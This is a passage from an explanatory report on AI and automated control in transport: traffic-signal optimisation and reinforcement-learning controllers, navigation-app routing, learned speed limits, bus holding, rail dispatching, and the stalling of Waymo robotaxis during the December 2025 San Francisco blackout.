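Research on reinforcement learning (RL) for traffic signals has also concentrated on vehicles, according to *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The paper's simulated controller for eight signals on a real street counted both pedestrians and vehicles, and reduced the average pedestrian's wait by up to 67% compared with fixed-time signals. That reduction reflects the fixed plan's poor service to pedestrians as much as the controller's performance.

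### How Green Light makes a recommendation

Google's Green Light, launched in 2023, needs no new detectors in the road, because phones running Google Maps already show how cars move. Google Research's *Green Light* sets out the process:

1. The software infers the present timing from places where cars repeatedly stop and start. It estimates the cycle, the green split, the coordination with nearby lights and whether detectors influence the signal.
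2. It models how often cars stop, how long they wait and how this changes over the day.
3. It recommends an adjustment, such as a few more seconds of green for one road or a different offset.
4. A city engineer accepts or rejects the recommendation. Entering an accepted change in the city's own system can take as little as five minutes.
5. Two weeks later, Google reports the effect on stops and estimates the effect on emissions.

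This is advisory mode, and it suits signal timing because a plan can stay in place for months. Operators at Google's data centres, by contrast, found it too much work to carry out cooling recommendations by hand. The disadvantage is that the signals do not respond to an accident or a football match unless the city's own equipment adjusts them.

Google often says Green Light could cut stops by up to 30% and emissions by 10% at intersections. These are early figures averaged from coordinated intersections, and the emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. The climate benefit is also limited. A 2022 US Congressional Budget Office report, cited by Scientific American, attributed only about 2% of the country's transport emissions to congestion.

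Green Light was running in 18 cities by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). It has also started in São Paulo, which has about 6,000 intersections with signals. Veja's *Google leva IA aos semáforos de São Paulo para tentar reduzir trânsito* reports that engineers at the city's traffic agency make the decisions there too.

### Boston's figures and their baseline

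Boston has published more detailed results than most cities. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, engineers had used Google's recommendations at 114 intersections since April 2024. In the second phase, average delay at newly retimed intersections fell by 13.5% and unnecessary stops by 20%. At the best location, delay fell by 24%. The traffic-data company INRIX helped evaluate the changes, but the city's *Project Green Light* also lists Google and its own Traffic Management Center as partners in the evaluation, so it was not fully independent.

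The baseline appears to be each intersection's earlier timing. The city does not state how old those plans were or report a comparison with similar intersections it left alone. For example, if average delay fell 13.5%, from 40 to 34.6 seconds, while delay at untouched intersections nearby fell 5% over the same months, the retimed intersections would have dropped to 38 seconds anyway, and the new timing would have saved 8.9%. Choosing congested intersections is also a problem, because some were probably unusually congested at the time and would have improved without new timing.

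Even a perfect before-and-after measurement would show only that the new plan beat the old one, not that Google's software did better than an engineer with time to look at the same intersection. Boston could test this, since its engineers carried out 81 ordinary retimings in the same fiscal year. They could randomly assign intersections to Green Light or an ordinary retiming and leave a third group unchanged.

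Henry Liu of the University of Michigan gave Scientific American a similar warning about his own system. It cut time at intersections by as much as 20% and stops by as much as 30% in Birmingham, Michigan, but the town had fixed-time lights based on old traffic counts. "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to," Liu said. Google's early figures came from 70 intersections, most of which also had no adaptive control.

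A new signal plan can also be a weak baseline, because it may be worse than the one it replaced. Google's researchers studied real changes to signal plans, mainly to the cycle, across 10 cities with more than 9,900 intersections, and found that many increased delay. This is a good reason to measure results after every change, whether software or an engineer proposed it.

### What Seattle and Manchester rejected

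Seattle tried one of Green Light's recommendations and then restored the old timing because the change "did not result in a net benefit", a city spokesperson told Scientific American. The city called its overall results positive. Advisory mode worked as intended in this case, although the engineers could only discover the problem by trying the change on real traffic.

In Manchester, engineers often ignored Green Light's recommendations. Many of the city's signals delay cars on purpose, to give buses priority or to keep commuters out of residential streets. The software was designed to reduce stops for cars and counted this delay as waste.

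Suppose a new signal timing saves 3 seconds for each of 200 cars an hour but makes one bus with 50 people wait 20 seconds longer. Counted by vehicle, the change saves 600 seconds and adds 20. Counted by person, with one person in each car, it saves 600 seconds and adds 1,000. Both calculations are correct, but an engineer who wants people to take the bus would reject the change.

Google avoided many such conflicts by choosing test intersections away from bus and bicycle lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings, so the results are less useful as a guide to a city centre. Engineers also have to consider drivers who change their route when a road gets faster, which a count of stops at one intersection does not capture.

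### Reinforcement learning under changed demand

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained an RL controller in a simulator for a hypothetical intersection of two roads, with separate left-turn lanes and no right turns. The controller takes as input the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current green light has lasted, then picks the next pair of compatible phases. Its reward falls as the vehicles' total delay rises.

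The researchers compared it with vehicle-actuated control, optimised separately for each test pattern of traffic. This is a stronger baseline than the fixed-time plans used in many RL studies. In Alsaqabi's simulation of an intersection in Kuwait, for example, RL cut delay by 46% compared with fixed-time control but by 34% compared with actuated control. A delay of 100 seconds with fixed timing would be about 82 seconds with actuated control and 54 with RL.

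Kwesiga and colleagues trained one model on a single traffic pattern and another on three. On the pattern that both had seen in training, delay was 11 to 32% lower than with actuated control, depending on the movement. New patterns gave more mixed results:

| Test pattern | Trained on one pattern | Trained on three patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Better on all eight movements | Better on all eight movements |
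| New, fairly similar to the first pattern | Better on most movements, but not westbound through traffic | Much the same |
| New, very different from the first pattern | Worse than actuated control on eastbound through traffic and left turns | Better on most movements, slightly worse on two left turns with little traffic |

The single-pattern model failed because traffic from one direction had changed a lot and the timing it had learned no longer fitted. Training on more patterns largely fixed this, but the two quiet left turns still fared worse, for a reason that more training would not necessarily remove. If 1,000 drivers an hour save 3 seconds each, the total saving is 3,000 seconds, while making 60 left-turning drivers wait an extra 30 seconds each adds only 1,800. The model is rewarded for that exchange, so a city that wants a limit on any driver's wait has to build it in separately.

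All tests used traffic between 50 and 105% of the intersection's capacity. Below that range, minimum green times determine most of the timing, and well above it, most phases run to their maximum length under any controller. The simulator gave the network accurate vehicle counts. Kwesiga and colleagues name sensor failures and coordination between several intersections as future work. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) puts unexpected demand first among the obstacles to practical use.

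### Learned control in real streets

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that field deployments of RL remain rare, and presents one. Its controller is a language model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on the kind of chip used in phones. The model was first trained on 3,000 traffic situations, with a reward for choosing the same phase as human experts, and then on a simulated grid of 16 intersections, with a higher reward for shorter queues and waits. Neighbouring intersections choose their phases in turn, so one can send the next a message, for instance that an ambulance is coming.

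Zou and colleagues report that the model now manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. They also report that average queues fell by more than 5% and that operators' workload for planning signal phases and handling incidents fell by more than half. These are the researchers' own figures, and some of the researchers work for the company PCITECH. Ordinary variation in traffic could also change queues by 5%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison period.

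The model writes out its reasoning before each decision, which could help an engineer find a mistake. But Zou and colleagues criticise other systems because the explanations a language model adds can differ from the controller's real logic. The same doubt applies to some extent here, since the model may not have chosen the phase for the reason it wrote, even if that reason is plausible.

In August 2025, San Anselmo in California installed an AI controller at the busiest intersection in its county. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes how the controller tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best timing from a list of allowable plans. Time spent in traffic there fell by about 30%. The department does not describe the controller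 as RL, and simulating each option before choosing is closer to model predictive control. The result comes from one intersection, so it doesn't show whether delays grew at the next light.

These trials are hard to compare with simulations. In one simulation of Sheppard Avenue in Toronto, an RL controller cut vehicles' total time by up to 19% compared with the city's signal plan, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026). A better street trial would alternate the new and old controllers daily, as Luo and colleagues did with cooling plants, and also measure the neighbouring intersections.

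### The conflict monitor

None of these controllers can be relied on to prevent conflicting greens, and none needs to be. Kwesiga and colleagues built the rule into their software by giving every forbidden choice such a low score that the network never picked it. That works as long as the software runs correctly and the lights follow its commands. A short circuit or a stuck switch can turn on a green light without any command from the software.

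Signal cabinets in the United States therefore contain a conflict monitor, which is separate hardware from the controller. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it checks the signals drivers see. A card inside the monitor, configured for that intersection, specifies which movements may have green together. If two conflicting movements both have green for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and switches the intersection to flashing red, which drivers treat as an all-way stop.

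The monitor does not determine which green was wrong. The lights usually keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor, even if the fault has disappeared. This delays traffic on a busy road, but it prevents a loose wire from producing the same conflict again a minute later. Flashing needs electricity, so the lights go dark in a power cut unless they have a backup supply.

Many monitors also detect a missing red light or a yellow that is too short. They don't need data on the traffic or on how the phase was chosen, so a city can replace a timetable with a neural network and keep the same monitor. But the monitor doesn't check whether the timing is sensible. A controller can leave a side street on red for ten minutes without breaking any rule on the card, so engineers have to set a maximum wait elsewhere, preferably in something simpler than the program that chooses the phases.

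## Rerouting drivers, buses and trains

Traffic signals control when cars may move, but drivers choose which roads to take, often using directions from a phone. Buses and trains have fixed routes, so when they run late, someone has to decide which ones should wait.

### When a new road slows everyone down

The best route for one driver can be worse for drivers overall, because each extra car on a busy road delays the others. Drivers who choose the fastest route don't account for the delay they cause.

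Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre every morning. The northern route starts with a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars using it and ends with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

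The city then opens a short link between the two narrow roads that takes almost no time to cross. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads and needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches. Closing the link would save everyone 15 minutes.

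The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968. It occurs only when drivers choose routes for themselves and the link draws them from roads that traffic hardly slows onto roads that it slows a lot. The amount of traffic also has to be in a certain range:

| Drivers | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 min | 40 min |
| 3,000 | 60 min | 60 min |
| 4,000 | 65 min | 80 min |
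| 6,000 | 75 min | 90 min |
| 9,000 | 90 min | 90 min |

With fewer than 3,000 drivers the link helps, and from 9,000 upwards nobody gains by using it.

A coordinator who could assign routes to all 4,000 drivers would achieve a slightly shorter average trip than closing the link would. The best split sends 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes, for an average of 64.7 minutes. But the 500 would take only 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so most drivers would have a good reason to disobey.

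### Navigation apps as controllers

A navigation app is part of a feedback loop. It measures speeds through its users' phones and recommends a route to each driver, and the drivers' choices change the speeds it measures next. But it usually optimizes each driver's own travel time and has no setpoint for the network as a whole. Several competing apps do this on the same roads.

The apps help many of their users. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Arora, Li and colleagues simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time. Those whose route the app changed saved 12.5%. The simulation was run by Google researchers and used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic.

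The benefit of navigation apps depends on how many drivers use them. In simulations of four navigation services, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that routes concentrated on fewer roads as more drivers followed the recommendations. Carbon dioxide emissions fell in light traffic, but in heavy traffic they fell less or rose. In another simulation, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) found that traffic improved when 30–60% of drivers used live rerouting.

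Some of the recommended routes run through residential streets. In Sherman Oaks, in suburban Los Angeles, residents complained that commuters were speeding past their homes and rolling through stop signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New traffic apps may be pushing cars into residential areas* (2015). In Brookhaven, near Atlanta, traffic on some residential streets rose by 45,000 cars a day, NZ Herald reported. That figure is probably a total for several streets, since on a single street it would mean 31 extra cars a minute around the clock. It also does not isolate the effect of the apps, because population growth had already overwhelmed the main intersections nearby. A city councilman there said the apps had not created the traffic but had shown drivers shortcuts that only locals used to know.

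### Google's routing experiment in ten cities

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a field test of routing that takes other drivers into account. For six months, Google Maps alternated daily between its normal routing method and a modified one in ten large US cities. The modified method added an artificial penalty to about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city, so that the app favored alternative routes that took about as long and used similar types of road. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips.

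Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic. At the busiest times, the increase across all affected roads was 0.5%. Los Angeles, where the test targeted freeways, had the largest increase on targeted segments, about 4.6%, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026).

These gains are small, since a 20-minute drive at a 2% higher speed takes about 24 seconds less. But the alternative routes also took only about 30 seconds longer on average. If 2 out of 100 drivers lose 30 seconds each, total travel time falls as long as the other 98 gain more than about 0.6 seconds each.

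Google does not report how many drivers followed the new recommendations, but the measured effect includes those who ignored them, because the experiment compared all traffic on whole days. Alternating the methods also avoids much of the problem with Boston's signal retimings, which were compared only with an earlier period. However, Google's researchers ran the test on their own product, with colleagues from Berkeley and Stanford. A small effect on average speed is also weak evidence about noise or safety on any particular street.

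Larger gains might be possible with more coordination. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a study in which routes close to the best overall cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%. That would require changing many more trips, and drivers who lose several minutes are more likely to ignore the app than those who lose 30 seconds.

### Who controls the route

Drivers still choose their route, since they can ignore the app or use another one. But they can hardly object to a detour if they don't know the app has stopped preferring the fastest route. Google decides which routes its app offers, and it would not say whether local authorities knew about the experiment, according to iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien*.

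Cities control their streets but not the routes that navigation apps recommend. Brookhaven put up signs restricting turns at key intersections, but these also affect residents. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* reports that France went further with an August 2022 decree meant to stop apps from encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads.

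A California law approved in September 2026 requires the state's transport department to run a pilot study of navigation apps in one region, according to CalMatters' *AB 2015* (2026). The bill's April version, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2015* (2026), had called for a comprehensive study of state highways and local streets, including congestion that apps move from one road to another.

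### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

Road authorities have more power over speed than over routes. On a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, 67 overhead gantries display speed limits that change with the traffic. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) has set these limits since 8 March 2024, mainly to slow drivers before they reach the end of a queue. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first field deployment of its kind.

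The same neural network chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each gantry every 30 seconds. Its inputs are the speed and density of traffic from two nearby sensors and the limit just chosen for the next gantry down the road. Its reward favours low limits in congestion, gradual slowing before a queue and high limits when the road is clear. The researchers expected low compliance, so they trained the network in a simulator in which only 5% of drivers obeyed the limits, though even a few obedient drivers can slow the cars behind them.

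Fixed rules then restrict the network's choices:

- Limits may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next. Gantries are about half a mile apart, so a drop from 70 to 30 takes about two miles.
- The limit must stay close to the actual speed of traffic, so that the authority can easily explain it to drivers. This rules out some unusual strategies for dissolving traffic jams.
- No limit may exceed the legal maximum for that section, which operators can lower for roadworks.
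- A single gantry may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours. If three in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, the middle one changes to 50.

The system made 34 million decisions in its first six months. About 98% of the network's choices took effect unchanged, but this figure excludes gantries with a lower legal maximum and includes quiet hours. In the eastbound rush hour, the share was 86.5%, so the fixed rules changed the network's choices most often when traffic was heavy.

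When a crash or other unexpected event caused congestion, the controller responded in less than a minute on average, while reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the congestion began. It also responded faster than the rule-based program it replaced, and it correctly warned drivers of slow traffic 88.6% of the time.

Crashes on the corridor fell by 26%, and secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, fell by 50%. Zhang and colleagues call these figures preliminary. The comparison period had no variable speed limits, so the effect of RL can't be separated from the effect of having such limits at all. Other differences between the years may also have affected crash numbers.

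Operators watch the road and record incidents, but individual speed limits change without their input because the gantries produce 134 decisions a minute. Drivers still choose how fast to go.

### Why buses bunch

Bus passengers often wait far longer than the timetable suggests, and then two buses arrive together. Suppose buses run every 10 minutes, two passengers a minute arrive at each stop, and each takes 3 seconds to board. A bus on time picks up 20 people in 60 seconds. A bus that is 2 minutes late picks up 24 people in 72 seconds, so it falls another 12 seconds behind. The next bus, 8 minutes behind it, picks up only 16 people and gains 12 seconds. After ten stops, the second bus has almost caught up with the first.

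Holding a bus at a stop can break this feedback loop. The simplest rule holds the bus until the gap ahead is back to its target, so a bus with a 6-minute gap ahead would wait 4 minutes to restore a gap of 10. *Effect of Transit Signal Priority on Bus Service Reliability* (2018) uses a gentler rule that looks both ways:

```
holding time = 0.2 × (gap behind − gap ahead), or zero if this is negative
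```

If a bus is 6 minutes behind the bus in front and 14 minutes ahead of the next one, it waits 0.2 × (14 − 6) = 1.6 minutes. The gaps become 7.6 and 12.4 minutes, and the rule can correct the remaining difference at later stops.

Holding the bus delays the people on board, by a total of 48 passenger-minutes if there are 30 of them. More people arrive at a stop during a long gap than during a short one, so evening out the gaps reduces the average wait, in this case from 5.8 minutes to about 5.3. With 40 passengers arriving at each stop over the two gaps, this saves about 20 passenger-minutes per stop, so the total saving exceeds the delay by the third stop if the spacing lasts. However, *Analysis and simulation of intervention strategies against bus bunching* (2020) found that excessive holding creates large gaps of its own.

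Holding is the most widely used remedy for bunching, according to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026). The rule is simple, but it is hard to apply well because traffic and passenger numbers are unpredictable, drivers behave differently, and each hold affects the rest of the route. A dispatcher or program can calculate the holding time, but on an ordinary bus the driver has to carry out the hold.

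Field trials can test whether drivers and dispatchers manage this in ordinary service. *Stability and Optimal Design of Adaptive Linear Bus Holding* (2026) cites two such trials, by Cats (2014) and by Berrebi, Crudden and Watkins (2018), which examined performance and practicality. It also notes that a bus can achieve the same effect by driving more slowly, which may annoy passengers less than waiting at a stop.

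*From Observation to Intervention* proposes software that learns when to hold buses by studying past journeys on which no bus was held. This avoids experimenting on passengers, but the software has to infer the effect of holding a bus without any examples, much as the first hotel agent had to infer the effect of opening a valve.

### Driverless metros

Automation has gone much further on metros. Lille in France opened a driverless line in 1983, and about three decades later Paris converted its busy Line 1, which dates from 1900. These trains start, stop and open their doors without staff on board.

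Metros suit automation because the operator controls almost everything on the track. There are no crossings or other vehicles, and many driverless lines have platform doors that keep people off the rails. The control system tracks each train's position and limits how far the one behind may go. A train at 80 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 247 metres to stop, so it has to stay at least that distance plus a safety margin from any obstacle. A separate safety layer applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time.

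That braking happens in unattended mode. People in a control centre supervise the service, talk to passengers and decide what to do if a train breaks down.

### Rescheduling a disrupted railway

Driving a train automatically is a different task from deciding which train should go first. On a main-line railway, fast, slow and freight trains share tracks, and one late train can disrupt many others. Dispatchers still make most decisions about which train goes first.

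Suppose two trains approach a single-track section from opposite ends, and each needs 5 minutes to cross it. Train B, with 100 passengers, arrives at 12:02, and train A, with 300, arrives late at 12:04. If B goes first, A waits 3 minutes, a delay of 900 passenger-minutes. If A goes first, B waits 7 minutes, a delay of 700 passenger-minutes. Letting A go first therefore causes less delay, unless it makes 20 of B's passengers miss a connection and wait another 30 minutes. That would add 600 passenger-minutes, bringing the total to 1,300.

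Each additional conflict doubles the number of combinations, and each choice can create new conflicts further along the line. A poor series of choices can end in deadlock, where trains block each other and none can move.

Rescheduling software may not help train dispatchers much if it covers only one section of a line. Dispatchers then have to fit the rest of the timetable around a plan they did not make, according to *Railway Operation Rescheduling System via Dynamic Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which therefore proposes software that reschedules the whole line. In Germany, the track operator DB InfraGO is working on software to support its dispatchers, which *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes.

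### How dispatchers and software could share decisions

AI4REALNET, the European project behind the power-grid competition described earlier, also studies railways. It tests its methods in Flatland, a simulator in which trains move from cell to cell on a simplified track network. Flatland reproduces the conflicts that arise when trains need the same track, but it leaves out much of what makes a real railway difficult to run.

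In *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa, shows a railway example that combines two planning methods. Conflict-based search plans each train separately, looks for collisions and replans until none remain. It finds the best solution but can be slow. Prioritised planning is faster, but it plans one train after another and treats the earlier ones as fixed, which can leave poor routes for later trains. The researchers compare the fast method's plans with the slow method's solutions, then adjust a penalty for using each piece of track to bring the fast method's routes closer to the best ones.

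The project considers three ways to divide the work between people and software, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on CORDIS, the EU's research website. People can keep full control while AI software warns them of risks and suggests actions, people and software can learn from each other, or the software can take full control. The project is also developing a system in which several software agents negotiate a solution, supervised by a human "director" whose job would be closer to setting priorities than to choosing each train's path.

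By September 2025, the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 measures for its three fields. The measures cover the operators' workload and trust as well as the software's performance. During the tests, other programs simulate failures and cyberattacks. According to Bessa's slides, humans remain accountable, so workload is an important measure because a dispatcher who has no time to examine a suggestion is responsible for a decision they didn't really make.

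No one has yet shown that RL can handle a real rail network. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) tested a new RL method in Flatland and still described reliability and performance at full scale as unsolved. Current methods explore too few choices about when to dispatch trains and perform poorly in dense traffic, when dispatchers most need help.

An interlocking prevents conflicting routes, whether a person or a program chooses the order of trains. This separate safety equipment locks the points and keeps signals at red until a route is clear. Like the conflict monitor at traffic lights, it does not check efficiency, so a program could still send a slow freight train ahead of ten full expresses.

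## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Driverless taxis, unlike driverless metros, share their route with other traffic and depend on signals that can lose power. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at intersections and blocked streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday.

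### From the fire to the suspension

The table combines four accounts. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports the outage times given by the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric. Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to state regulators. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's version, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive.

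| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins. It peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | The cars' requests for remote help rise far above the usual number |
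| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to another fire |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo about the same car |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo tells the mayor that all cars have pulled over or are returning to base |

The suspension did not clear the streets immediately. City staff received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, probably in part because cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark intersections.

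SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle in seven of the 42 incidents, in one case for 41 minutes. The true number of incidents was higher, because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

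### Why the cars waited

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote employee that it can go, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced this check as a precaution when its service was new. During the blackout, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

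Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. It does not explain in its filing why requests surged around 5 pm. The sun had just set, which may have made unlit intersections harder to judge.

The company also says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. According to its filing, 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that regulators would class as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to collect it. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 of these retrievals. It also says more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but this appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

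The company's success figure and the city's complaints are compatible. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without a two-minute stop. But even when most crossings succeed, a single car in the wrong place can delay an ambulance for 40 minutes.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different explanation, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing mentions only the backlog of requests. Extra staff could clear a backlog but could not answer a car that has no connection.

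### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose 300 cars each meet a dark signal every three minutes, which makes 100 crossings a minute. If 5% of these crossings lead to a request and each check takes one minute, an average of five people are busy at any time. At 50%, the average is fifty.

If the company has ten people on duty and 5% of crossings lead to a request, they can answer about 96% of requests at once. At 50%, they receive 50 requests in the first minute and can answer only ten. The queue grows until so few cars are moving that they send just ten requests a minute. By then, about 60 cars are still moving and the other 240 are stopped, each waiting more than 20 minutes for an answer.

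The ten employees can keep up until about 10% of crossings lead to a request. Beyond that, the delay grows quickly even though each check still takes one minute, so a system like this can fail within minutes after working well for hours.

Waymo told the city's supervisors that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, CBS News reports. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or roughly 36 for each person on duty. Not all of the cars would have been on the road at once, and Waymo declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of staff to cars in operation.

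### When every car has the same problem

A small team can look after a large fleet if the cars run into trouble at different times and for unrelated reasons. If such problems produce an average of five requests for help a minute, the chance of getting 50 in one minute is practically zero. Judging by records from ordinary days, ten people would therefore seem plenty. This reasoning fails in a blackout, which gives every car the same problem at the same time. Any fallback sized for independent problems has this weakness, including the technicians who had to restart the trains stranded in Britain in 2019.

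Ordinary taxis avoid the problem because each has a driver who can decide whether to cross without waiting for an answer from a call centre. A fleet of 800 cars has 800 people making that decision, though many of them will decide badly.

The blackout also weakened the other fallbacks, and a second fallback is much less useful if the event that overloads the first overloads it too. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. Its facilities had lost power. The firefighters who had to push cars aside received 58% more calls than on an average day, and the emergency dispatchers who waited on hold received about 40% more.

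Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He also asked what would happen in an earthquake. Smart Cities Dive reports that two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley co-wrote a paper calling for regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies.

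Dozens of Waymo cars also got stuck on 4 July 2026, without a power cut, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of charge and needed a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The cars all got stuck because of a crowd, which is much easier to predict than a substation fire. The city now keeps robotaxis out of the area around large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company.

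### Fewer requests for confirmation

Waymo has made two changes aimed at the backlog. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals surge, so they can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and makes them ask less often. The company has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

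Whether fewer requests make the cars safer depends on how often the check catches a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and that a car mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. About half of the signals that look dark to the car are then working. If the car treated one of these as a four-way stop, it could run a red light, so asking a person is well worth the delay.

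In a blackout area where 90% of signals have no power, only about one in 90,000 signals that look dark is actually working. The check prevents very few mistakes there, and a car that waits for it may block an intersection. Telling the cars about the blackout is therefore a sound way to reduce their requests, and it probably makes them safer overall.

This reasoning fails if the blackout map is out of date. Once the power is back, about half of the apparently dark signals are working again, but cars that still rely on the map would cross without asking. The error would affect every car in the marked area. Waymo would need to remove areas from the map as carefully as it adds them, and its filing does not describe how it removes them.

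Waymo's filing does not show how often remote staff told a car not to go, which would be the most useful evidence. If they objected to one crossing in 1,000, dropping the check would allow seven mistakes in 7,000 crossings.

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human intervention would make the cars safer. He said the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that remote staff are there in case the software does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to require backup staff for catastrophic failures.

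A car could also have a fallback that needs no human answer, such as pulling over somewhere out of the way if nobody replies within a minute. Unlike a call centre, this would not get slower as more cars requested help, though a car on a congested street may have nowhere to pull over.

### What regulators required in 2026

Two state agencies oversee driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid passenger service.

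The California Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo about the blackout on 9 January. The company at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling this a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the number of stops. San Francisco wanted to know where each stop happened and how long it lasted. It also asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans scaled to their fleet size and to test them in exercises with local agencies.

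At a hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication problems. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

California's DMV approved new rules on 28 April, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules are only partly a response to the blackout, because they also implement a law that predates it. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, according to CDLLife, a trucking news site. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty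 Autonomous Trucks*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

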